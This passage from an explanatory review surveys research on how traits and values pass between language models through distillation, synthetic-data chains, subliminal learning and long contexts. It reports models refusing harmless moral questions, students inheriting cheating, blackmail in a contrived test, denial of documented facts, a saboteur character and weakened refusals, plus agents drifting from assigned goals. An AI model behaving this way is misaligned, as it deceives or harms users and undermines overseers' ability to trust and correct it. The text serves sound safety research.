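where the sum runs over all outputs and the program averages the result over the training inputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, credit this form to Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors. The temperature τ flattens both distributions by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. Suppose a teacher gives a picture a 90 percent chance of showing a cat, 9 percent a dog and 1 percent a car. At τ = 2 these become about 70, 22 and 7 percent, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. At τ = 1 the loss differs from KL(P‖Q) only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

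Developers can often see only the text a teacher writes, so they collect its answers and use them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the student. Averaged over enough answers, this loss has the same minimum as the other loss at τ = 1, but each answer shows only which tokens the teacher sampled, not how likely the alternatives were.

Both losses compare the student's behaviour with the teacher's only on inputs that the developers chose, and neither includes the teacher's weights. As with the CoinRun agents, a student can match the teacher on all of those inputs and still pursue a different goal on others.

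The student can also differ from the teacher on the chosen inputs with little effect on the loss. The loss here is KL(teacher ‖ student), so a rare behavior that only the student has adds very little to it.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton and colleagues found that a small student network with the same architecture as its teacher can become a near-perfect copy. They trained a teacher on 200 handwritten digits and distilled it into the student using several hundred thousand pictures. The two networks agreed on more than 99 percent of new digits.

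With a larger network and colour photographs from 100 categories, agreement between student and teacher on new pictures stayed below 80 percent. The best training recipe tested, with five networks acting jointly as the teacher, reached 86 percent. Some of this agreement did not come from imitation. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much, since good classifiers tend to give the same correct answers. Some students scored higher than their teachers, which was possible only because they did not copy some of the teachers' mistakes.

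Lack of capacity can't explain the gap, because the teacher's own weights would have been a perfect solution for an identical student, but training didn't find them. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of the training pictures after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. A mixture with one quarter teacher weights made little difference, but at three eighths agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. Starting from the teacher's initial random weights didn't help. The student became a faithful copy only when its starting point included enough of the teacher's final weights, which distillation is supposed to do without.

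These were image classifiers that mostly started from random weights, whereas language-model students usually start from a pretrained model, so the percentages may not apply to them. Later work has shown that students pick up more from a teacher than its correct answers. According to *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), pictures altered to fool a teacher also fooled its students more often than they fooled an independently trained network, even when distillation hadn't made the students more accurate. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined the public training histories of thirteen language models. After distillation, each model's answers resembled its teacher's more than they had before, and they still did at every later checkpoint. A student can evidently keep a lasting resemblance to its teacher while disagreeing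 with it on many inputs.

### Refusals lost on harmless data

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student that refuses harmful requests still does so after distillation from a teacher that also refuses them. It used three pairs of chat models, with teachers of 7 to 9 billion weights and students of 2 to 3 billion. Each student trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with half of the loss coming from the data set's own answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

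They also varied the prompt template, the special markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Some students trained with their usual chat template and others on plain text, but the main tests used the chat template for every student. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks.

| Student | HarmBench: before | Plain | Chat | SORRY-Bench: before | Plain | Chat |
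|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Distillation with the chat template weakened every student's refusals. The training data contained only harmless instructions, so the loss did not reward students for continuing to refuse harmful ones. The students did become better at following instructions, and they improved more with the chat template.

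The cause is less clear than the effect. When only the teacher or only the student used the chat template, most of the damage disappeared, and Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 17 or 18 percent instead of 51. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters most. But swapping which model used the chat template changed the rates by at most two points, so the combination seems to matter more than either model's template.

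They recommend training on plain text and deploying with the chat template, but caution that this needs more testing. When they put the harmful requests in plain text in further tests, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 20 percent before distillation, 41 percent after plain training and 72 percent after chat training. For Qwen, plain training was now slightly worse than chat training. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from testing the students in a different format from the one they trained in.

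### Routes to a reasoning model

Developers also use distillation to turn a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with two other methods, fine-tuning on written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The study matched each reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned model and averaged the results for each method. All figures are percentages under neutral instructions.

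| | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

The distilled models stayed closest to the baseline on toxicity, but they stereotyped people about twice as often. They also refused many harmless moral questions while trying to answer questions about events they couldn't know about. They handled private data better than the baselines did. When a prompt contained people's personal details and three examples of refusing to reveal them, the distilled models leaked such details in 5 percent of cases and the baselines in 22 percent. With three examples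 that encouraged disclosure, the rates were 50 and 97 percent. But on a set of harmful prompts, the distilled models had a safety score of 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for instruction-tuned models.

Not all of this is necessarily a loss. The comparison measured one distilled model, a small Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* reports that the R1-distilled models it studied started from Qwen's mathematics models instead. If this student did too, it may never have had the refusals it seems to have lost. The comparison still shows how a finished reasoning model differs from a chat model of the same size, which is what matters to someone choosing between them.

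Kini and colleagues suggest KL divergence from the baseline as a warning sign, because the models that had moved furthest often had the sharpest regressions. It doesn't always work. On the toxicity prompts, the small distilled and reinforcement learning models had similar divergences, 357 and 346, although distilled models as a group produced much less toxic text than reinforcement learning models.

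A student can lose refusals in two quite different ways. It may become more willing to answer everything, or it may become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, separate these with a simple model. If R is the share of harmless requests that a system answers and S the share of harmful ones that it refuses, then

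ln[R/(1 − R)] + ln[S/(1 − S)] = K

where K measures how well the system tells the two apart. Suppose R and S are both 95 percent, so that K is about 5.9. If distillation raises R to 99 percent without changing K, S has to fall to about 78 percent. Published data from models whose refusal threshold researchers had varied roughly follow curves of this kind.

If R and S both fall, K must have fallen too. The distilled reasoning models refused more harmless questions and resisted fewer harmful ones, which suggests that K fell, though the two results come from different tests. Budathoki and colleagues also found that chat-template distillation more than halved the distance between Gemma's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A developer can correct a model that is too willing to comply by making it more cautious, but when K has fallen, the added caution also makes the model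 refuse more harmless requests.

### Chains of students

A student can in turn become a teacher, as when a developer distils a model from another developer's distilled model, or when a model trains on web text that earlier models wrote. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where an idealised chain of this kind ends up. They were studying how languages change through iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before.

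In their model, each learner sees some data d, such as a set of sentences, and has to infer the hypothesis h, such as a grammar, that produced them. It starts with a prior P(h), which describes how strongly it favours each hypothesis before it sees any data, and updates this by Bayes' rule:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to these new probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches P(h), whatever the first teacher knew.

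To see why, suppose that the hypotheses in one generation already follow the prior. The data they produce then have the distribution P(d), so the next learner picks hypothesis h with probability

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The prior reproduces itself, and under the conditions of the proof every other starting distribution moves towards it. The first teacher's data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every step.

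The proof requires that all learners share a prior and know how hypotheses produce data, and that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If learners pass on each of two hypotheses perfectly, the chain stays with whichever it reaches first. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random, the outcome also depends on how much data each generation receives.

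As an example, suppose a student can turn out either candid or flattering, and its prior for candid is 40 percent. A candid teacher's student turns out flattering 6 percent of the time, and a flattering teacher's student turns out candid 4 percent of the time. If the first teacher is candid, the chance that the n-th student is candid is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

Each generation keeps 90 percent of the previous generation's distance from the prior. After ten generations, 35 percent of the original distance is left, and the chance of a candid student is 61 percent. After twenty, 12 percent is left and the chance is 47 percent, even though a candid teacher produces a candid student 94 percent of the time at every generation.

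By contrast, small losses can't build up over ten successive copies of a hashed file, because each copying step either succeeds completely or produces a hash mismatch.

A developer can also prevent the build-up without copying weights, by storing the first teacher's answers and training every student on them. Each student is then one step from the original, so the tenth keeps 90 percent of the distance, as the first did. But the tenth gains nothing from what the other nine learned. If each student instead learned equally from the stored answers and from its predecessor, the share kept would level off at about 82 percent.

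Chains without stored data do not always lose what the first teacher taught either. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that, for one kind of Bayesian learner, giving each generation a suitable number of examples keeps the chain close to its first teacher with high probability. For refusals, Yi and colleagues predict a threshold in one version of their model between chains that lose the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and chains that pass it on stably.

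It is unclear how well these proofs describe language models. A student that starts as a fresh copy of a pretrained model has that model's existing tendencies as its nearest thing to a prior. But *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that a chain of them may degenerate instead of settling at a prior.

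### Model collapse

This kind of degeneration is known as model collapse. When models train on text that earlier models wrote, common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round t as a mixture

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

where D₀ is the human data, pₜ the current model's output and λₜ the share of synthetic data.

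If λ is always 1, the model eventually produces only one outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial probability. A phrase that appears in one text out of a thousand has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data can never recover a phrase once it is gone. The learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied avoid this permanent loss because their prior keeps every hypothesis possible.

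Original data can do a similar job. Xie and Hu report that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it limits the damage. They cite a proof that training remains stable if the share of real data is high enough, though for language models the safe share depends on the task. They also write that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. "Collapse" may mean different things in these claims, since Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite a paper that found eight definitions of it.

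Guo and colleagues ran chains of ten generations. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages from its predecessor. They measured how systematically the form of sentences followed their meaning. In chains that began with ordinary text, this measure peaked at 0.47 and ended at 0.31. In chains that began with artificially regular text, it peaked at 0.54 and ended at 0.33. The chains finished close together despite their different starting points, much as iterated learning predicts. Only selecting passages useful for tasks such as answering questions prevented the decline; discarding passages at random did not.

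As with rehearsal, original data can protect values only if it contains examples of them.

### Values over several generations

Most research on model collapse measures text, but a few recent experiments have tracked traits closer to values. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that a gender gap in how well models identified people's professions grew over rounds of training on synthetic data. The gap grew more steadily when the researchers kept updating the same model.

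Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about human nature and misalignment. They gave a model one trait, used its answers to train a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated this for up to twenty rounds. The traits mostly held steady or faded. They held better with more training data per round, so traits need not decay as fast as in the candid-student example. In a version that trained on free-standing documents, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Such growth was fragile, and in one case adding two examples to the first data set turned it into decay. A model that became extremely optimistic about luck ended up writing mostly emojis.

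The outcome changed when Roe and colleagues used preference training and continued from the latest model in each round instead of a fresh copy of the original. Each round's training favoured the latest model's answers over the original's, and traits often grew to an extreme. This growth mostly disappeared when each round started from the original model. A stored original can therefore limit a trait's growth even if the training data come from its successors.

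Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured the decline of a single preference more closely. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to favour owls and followed each through ten generations of students, which learned only from number sequences that the previous generation had written. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers named owls in every answer, the first generation of students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original Qwen model never named owls in 300 answers.

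From the first student to the tenth, the preference kept an average of about 90 percent of its strength at each step. The rate rose from 86 percent over the early steps to 93 percent over the later ones, so a forecast based on the early losses would have overestimated the later losses. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off above zero. They had also chosen two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output was usable as training data, so a typical chain might lose the preference sooner.

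## Whether values pass from one model to another

Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student model takes on a trait of its teacher from data that doesn't mention the trait. The preference for owls that Vo and colleagues followed through ten generations passed from model to model this way, in lists of numbers. A new model might therefore pick up its predecessor's good values along with its answers, but it might also pick up faults that nobody knew the predecessor had.

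### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, mainly in commercial models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría tested how general it is by repeating the experiment with models that anyone can download (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

The teacher was an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, an instruction that a model reads before the user's message. The researchers used the prompt to tell it to love a particular animal, such as pandas, then had it continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and used 10,000 of the rest as training data. The student started as the same original model, without the instruction, and trained on these replies. A control student trained in the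 same way on numbers that the original model produced without the instruction. The researchers then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

They also tried actors and politicians, and the most striking result came from a Qwen teacher whose prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump. Its student named Trump in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. The study reports such differences as log-odds ratios. If the student names the target with probability p and the control with probability q, the ratio is

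ln [p/(1 − p)] − ln [q/(1 − q)]

which comes to about 8.6 here. A rise from 10 to 20 percent would give only 0.8. The measure makes a rise from almost nothing look very large, so it is safer to read it together with the percentages.

Other traits passed on weakly or not at all. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Transfer was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost no transfer in any category. Transfer was also usually weaker when the teachers continued chess openings instead of number sequences, though nobody checked whether the moves were legal.

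The students also changed in ways the teachers' instructions didn't specify. The Qwen students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers gave a clear answer only about half the time, while the control did so 99 percent of the time. Most of their other replies neither named an animal nor refused. In the experiments with politicians, the original Qwen model and the control declined to name a favourite in 20 to 25 percent of cases, and the students declined less often.

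Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control sequences. Its AUC was 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. This means the classifier had a 53% chance of scoring a randomly chosen teacher sequence above a randomly chosen control sequence.

A student can still learn from a difference this small. Suppose a love of pandas raises the chance that a number ends in 7 from 10 to 11 percent. Counting the 7s in single sequences of ten numbers would also give an AUC of about 0.53. But 10,000 such sequences contain 100,000 numbers, so about 11,000 would end in 7 instead of 10,000, and chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 200. The real differences are probably spread over many patterns, but they too can add up over the whole data set. Someone reading the sequences one at a time would not notice them.

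In theory, the data are enough to identify the teacher's instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) considers how well the original model predicts the teacher's answers when it reads a given instruction. As with the distillation loss, the fit is best when the model's probabilities equal the teacher's, which happens when it reads the teacher's own instruction. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but the idea also worked in practice. Hu and colleagues took number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and searched for the instruction that made a set of 10,000 sequences most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the search produced a readable text that named the right animal. One text from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

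The search also succeeded on some data sets that had given their students no preference at all, so the trait was in the data even though the students had not learned it. When Hu and colleagues changed which of the student's weights training could update, some models that had seemed unable to learn the trait acquired it. If a student doesn't acquire a trait, that is therefore only weak evidence that the data don't contain it.

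### One direction in the activations

How does a student get from slightly unusual numbers to a love of cats? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that most of the change lies along a single direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They measured two average shifts:

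teacher's shift = activations with the "love cats" instruction − activations with a neutral one

student's shift = student's activations − original model's activations, both with the neutral instruction

Each shift has a size and a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two shifts is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's for every trait. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

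Two shifts can be aligned without either causing the preference, so the researchers tested whether the direction was sufficient and necessary. When they added the teacher's shift to the original model's activations, without any instruction to love cats, students trained on the numbers it wrote acquired the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the direction from the teacher's activations, training on the numbers had almost no effect on students. Adding the student's shift to the untrained model's activations also produced the preference. Resetting the trained student's activations along this direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference.

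The direction therefore explains much of the effect, but not all of it. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that in Qwen it neither fully reproduces nor fully removes the love of cats. Most of their teacher models also got their traits from a prompt, and traits acquired through long training might be less simple.

Their account helps explain why some traits pass on and others don't. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly adding each teacher's shift made the original model favour the animal. The stronger this effect was, the more the students tended to acquire the preference, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift had no effect, and the students acquired no preference. Peacocks were an exception at first, but that preference appeared with longer training.

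Students also learned randomly chosen directions, which had no recognisable meaning and caused no change in behaviour that anyone could name. A student can evidently inherit an internal change from its teacher that a test of named traits would not detect.

The account also explains why this kind of transfer is weak between dissimilar models. A "love cats" shift makes a model write about cats, but it also changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways that depend on that network's particular weights. The filter removes the text about cats and leaves the pattern in the numbers. A student that started from the same weights can match that pattern by shifting in the same direction. In a different network, the pattern may correspond to another concept or to none.

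To test this, Blank and colleagues shifted two models, Qwen and OLMo, each along its own direction for a trait, and measured how well each then predicted text written by a teacher with that trait. The shifts improved prediction most reliably when the text came from the same model, and OLMo's shifts made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This evidence is indirect because the test didn't train any student on another model's numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) did train students this way in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and found weak transfer.

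### What kind of training it takes

Most of these students trained with a low-rank method known as LoRA. It leaves a layer's original weights W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r determines how many numbers B and A contain, and α scales the result. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, B and A together contain only 65,536 numbers.

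Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in any of three models when training could change all the weights. They also found that subliminal learning depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few weights with very large gradients dominate every step and the weak signal from the teacher has little effect. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale the steps for each weight separately, and students trained with them acquired the trait.

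In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change. They concluded that the low-rank method caused the whole effect.

They also showed that a test can easily miss an inherited trait. Some of their students learned from a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves in 97.9 percent of answers when tested with the same prompt. With the same weights, the rate was 13.0 percent under an empty prompt and 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt.

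Feng and colleagues have since corrected the claim about rank. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate for every rank, which put the lowest ranks at a disadvantage. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights could all change.

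With 500,000 different sequences, however, training all the weights also transmitted the trait strongly. Plain gradient descent worked too if the data were varied enough. In runs of equal length, it transmitted the trait from 100,000 different sequences but not from 10,000 repeated 30 times. Transmission therefore requires neither low-rank training nor an adaptive optimiser. Feng and colleagues selected the learning rates that produced the strongest preference, so a typical training run might show a smaller effect.

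They suggest that a student model acquires the trait when doing so is the simplest way to fit the data. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise each sequence. With fewer adjustable weights or many more examples, memorising is harder, and a single change that makes all the sequences slightly more probable fits them better. If this is right, developers can't assume that the effect will disappear in larger training runs.

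Some ways of keeping a model close to its original can backfire. When Feng and colleagues penalized the size of weight changes, high-rank students that had barely acquired the preference without the penalty acquired it strongly. In a related experiment with preference training, a stronger KL penalty also increased transfer.

Yet Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reduced transfer by penalizing the student's divergence from the original model, measured as KL(original‖student). The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. They tested it on five models learning mathematics from the written reasoning of teacher models that favored particular animals. Training raised the students' probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points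 without the penalty and 0.9 with it. Mathematics scores rose almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0). Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, perhaps because the students had already begun to acquire the trait.

The two studies penalise different things. A limit on how far the weights move still lets the student fit the teacher's unusual patterns, whereas this KL penalty discourages that. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because a KL penalty increased transfer in the preference-training experiment. For now, developers would have to test any such safeguard on their own kind of training.

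Favourite animals are also very simple traits, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can acquire more complex ones in this way, including better letter counting and a tendency to cheat when working as an agent. The results depended heavily on the exact set-up, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how common it is.

### How much of a weakened refusal passes on

Refusing harmful requests matters more to developers than liking owls. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to different degrees. Each teacher answered harmless questions, and a student of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers to the same questions from the unweakened teacher. The researchers then gave all the models 100 harmful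 requests and calculated the transfer ratio:

τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's) / (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − original teacher's)

A ratio of 0 means none of the weakening reached the student, and a ratio of 1 means all of it did. At the mildest of five levels, the teachers had barely changed, so the ratio meant little. The table gives the other four levels, with unsafe answers in percent.

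| Teacher's refusals | Llama teacher | Llama student | τ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Slightly weakened | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderately weakened | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Badly weakened | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Most weakened | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

Qwen students picked up a substantial share of their teacher's unsafe behavior at every level in the table. Llama students picked up almost none until their teacher complied with nearly every harmful request. A developer who tested only a student of the moderately weakened Llama teacher would have found it about as safe as the control, although the teacher gave unsafe answers almost half the time.

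The exact ratios are uncertain. With 100 requests, the true rate for the last Qwen student could plausibly be between 50 and 69 percent. An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe. At the last level, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, which may have affected its student.

It is also unclear how much of this transfer was subliminal, because ordinary answers reveal more about the teacher than numbers do. A teacher with weakened refusals may add fewer warnings or agree more readily, even when the question is harmless. The student could have learned this behavior directly from the answers and then applied it to harmful requests.

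### Traits that cross between different models

Researchers have also reported transfer between model families when the training data is broader, as Jürß and Liò (2026) note in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*.

Developers can run into this without looking for it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigates three unwanted traits of Gemini models: they sometimes doubt that the year is 2026, they express distress when a user repeatedly tells them they are wrong, and they resort to blackmail in one highly contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from another model's training set. The answers came from a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in some runs and from models outside Google in others.

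Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed the date confusion and the blackmail, while students trained on other models' answers to the same questions largely did not. The distress depended more on which questions the training used than on which model answered them, so the three faults of the same model did not all pass on in the same way.

Removing the obvious examples hardly helped. When the researchers deleted every question whose answers mentioned a date, the student was about as confused as before. When they kept those questions but used answers from other models, the confusion went away. The same was true of blackmail and questions that involved role-play. Each group made up less than a tenth of the data. The researchers suspect that milder or related behaviour in the remaining answers has the same effect when the obvious examples are gone.

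Google DeepMind doubts that this is subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different initial weights. But the same company built both, so they could still have much in common. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, therefore tried teacher and student models from different companies.

One teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44 percent of a set of documented facts that are politically sensitive in China. The student, a pretrained Llama model, denied about 1 percent. Conmy trained the student on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general questions, after a filter removed the only four that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student then denied about 35 percent. Something in the remaining answers must have passed on the tendency to deny these facts, possibly their treatment of politics in general.

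Blackmail transferred less consistently. A Gemma teacher that chose it nearly every time raised the rate in one of Nvidia's models from about 5 to 26 percent, but had almost no effect on a pretrained Qwen model. Conmy checked whether the Qwen model was too incompetent to attempt blackmail and found little support for that explanation.

A good trait also passed from one model to another. When Conmy added 660 questions about China to the training data, with honest answers from a Gemma model, the Llama student's rate of denial fell to about 5 percent. But the developer had to know about the problem first, and the test covered only that subject.

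### Inheriting values or learning them again

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* gives some reason to think that supervised fine-tuning is the stage at which a developer could pass good values in general from one model to the next. The researchers compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two scored much the same on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals, misaligned choices and cheating. Supervised fine-tuning is also when a new model can learn from answers that an older one wrote. The researchers caution that other companies' models, and future versions of Gemini, may differ.

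A developer can also train each new model on the same written description of the character it should have. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 11 characters. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as one about being willing to joke about one's own mistakes. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered questions in character. The researchers then trained each student model to prefer these answers to its own. Afterwards, the student wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, and they trained it on those as well.

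To measure the result, the researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as *pedantic* or *supportive*, without revealing its choice. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's reply. From 25,000 replies, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

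Three quite different models can thus acquire similar characters from one short text, without inheriting them from earlier versions of themselves. All three also learned from the same teacher model, which served as the judge too, so the experiment doesn't show how much the text alone contributed. The traits mostly describe a manner of speaking, which is easier to copy than a goal. The procedure also doesn't depend on whether the character is good. One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, and the training moved the models' preferences towards that character too.

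Successive commercial models often resemble one another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models from several companies on situations in which two values conflict. Models from the same company generally had similar priorities. All the Claude models, for example, emphasized ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. For some other values, priorities varied more between individual models than between companies.

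Models can also resemble one another while their values change steadily. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared several generations of Qwen, Llama and GPT models on ten basic human values. Early and small Qwen models gave scattered answers that partly overlapped with those of human respondents, while the answers of later and larger models clustered tightly around a narrower set of values. Size and generation changed together, so it is hard to tell which caused the shift.

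Such comparisons can't show why the models resemble each other. A company may train each new model on the same written principles, on similar human data, on its predecessor's answers, or on all of these. If the resemblance comes from the principles, the company's document is what lasts, and each model learns it afresh and may interpret it differently. If it comes from the predecessor's answers, the new model can also inherit traits that no document describes.

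To separate the two, a developer could train one new model on the principles, with examples from an unrelated teacher, and another on the predecessor's answers without the principles, then compare both with the predecessor. Google DeepMind's experiment with swapping teachers comes close to half of this, and it shows that the source of the answers matters even when the questions stay the same. But it tracked faults, and nobody seems to have published the full comparison for values that a company wanted to keep.

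Training on a predecessor's answers is therefore a poor way to preserve a chosen set of values. The transfer is partial and selective, and developers can't yet reliably predict which traits will transfer. Traits they didn't mean to pass on can transfer too. After training on answers to general questions, some of the Gemini student models expressed doubt about what year it was.

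## Behaviour that changes while the weights stay fixed

A model's behaviour can change without training. Each token it produces depends on its context, which is all the text it currently has as input. For an AI agent, this includes its instructions, the conversation, a record of what it has done so far and often notes it has written for itself. The weights file stays the same throughout, so its hash always matches.

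Reading a text can nevertheless have the same effect as editing the weights, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training*. In a transformer, an attention layer combines the current token with information from the rest of the context, and a further layer with weights W processes the result. Let a be the attention layer's output without some piece of text and a′ its output with that text. In the simplest case, the text has the same effect as adding this to the weights:

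ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Suppose W is the single row (1, 2), a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 1). The text raises the output from 1 to 3. Without the text, the weights (3, 2) would also give 3.

The computer never calculates ΔW, and each token would need a different one, so a single permanent edit can't usually replace the text.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in real programming sessions. They copied the context of one very long session at 12 points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions and then discarded it, so that the questions couldn't influence the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score for keeping the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that normally denied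 having preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

The shift often appeared early in the session. Replacing old parts of the context with a summary didn't reliably undo it, though a short reminder did in nearly all the models tested. However, this was a change in how the models talked, and a model can talk more freely while working towards the same goals.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

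Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured something closer to goals. Their agents managed a fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment instead, and no stock served both aims. The researchers defined drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit stocks − money in environmental stocks) / total budget

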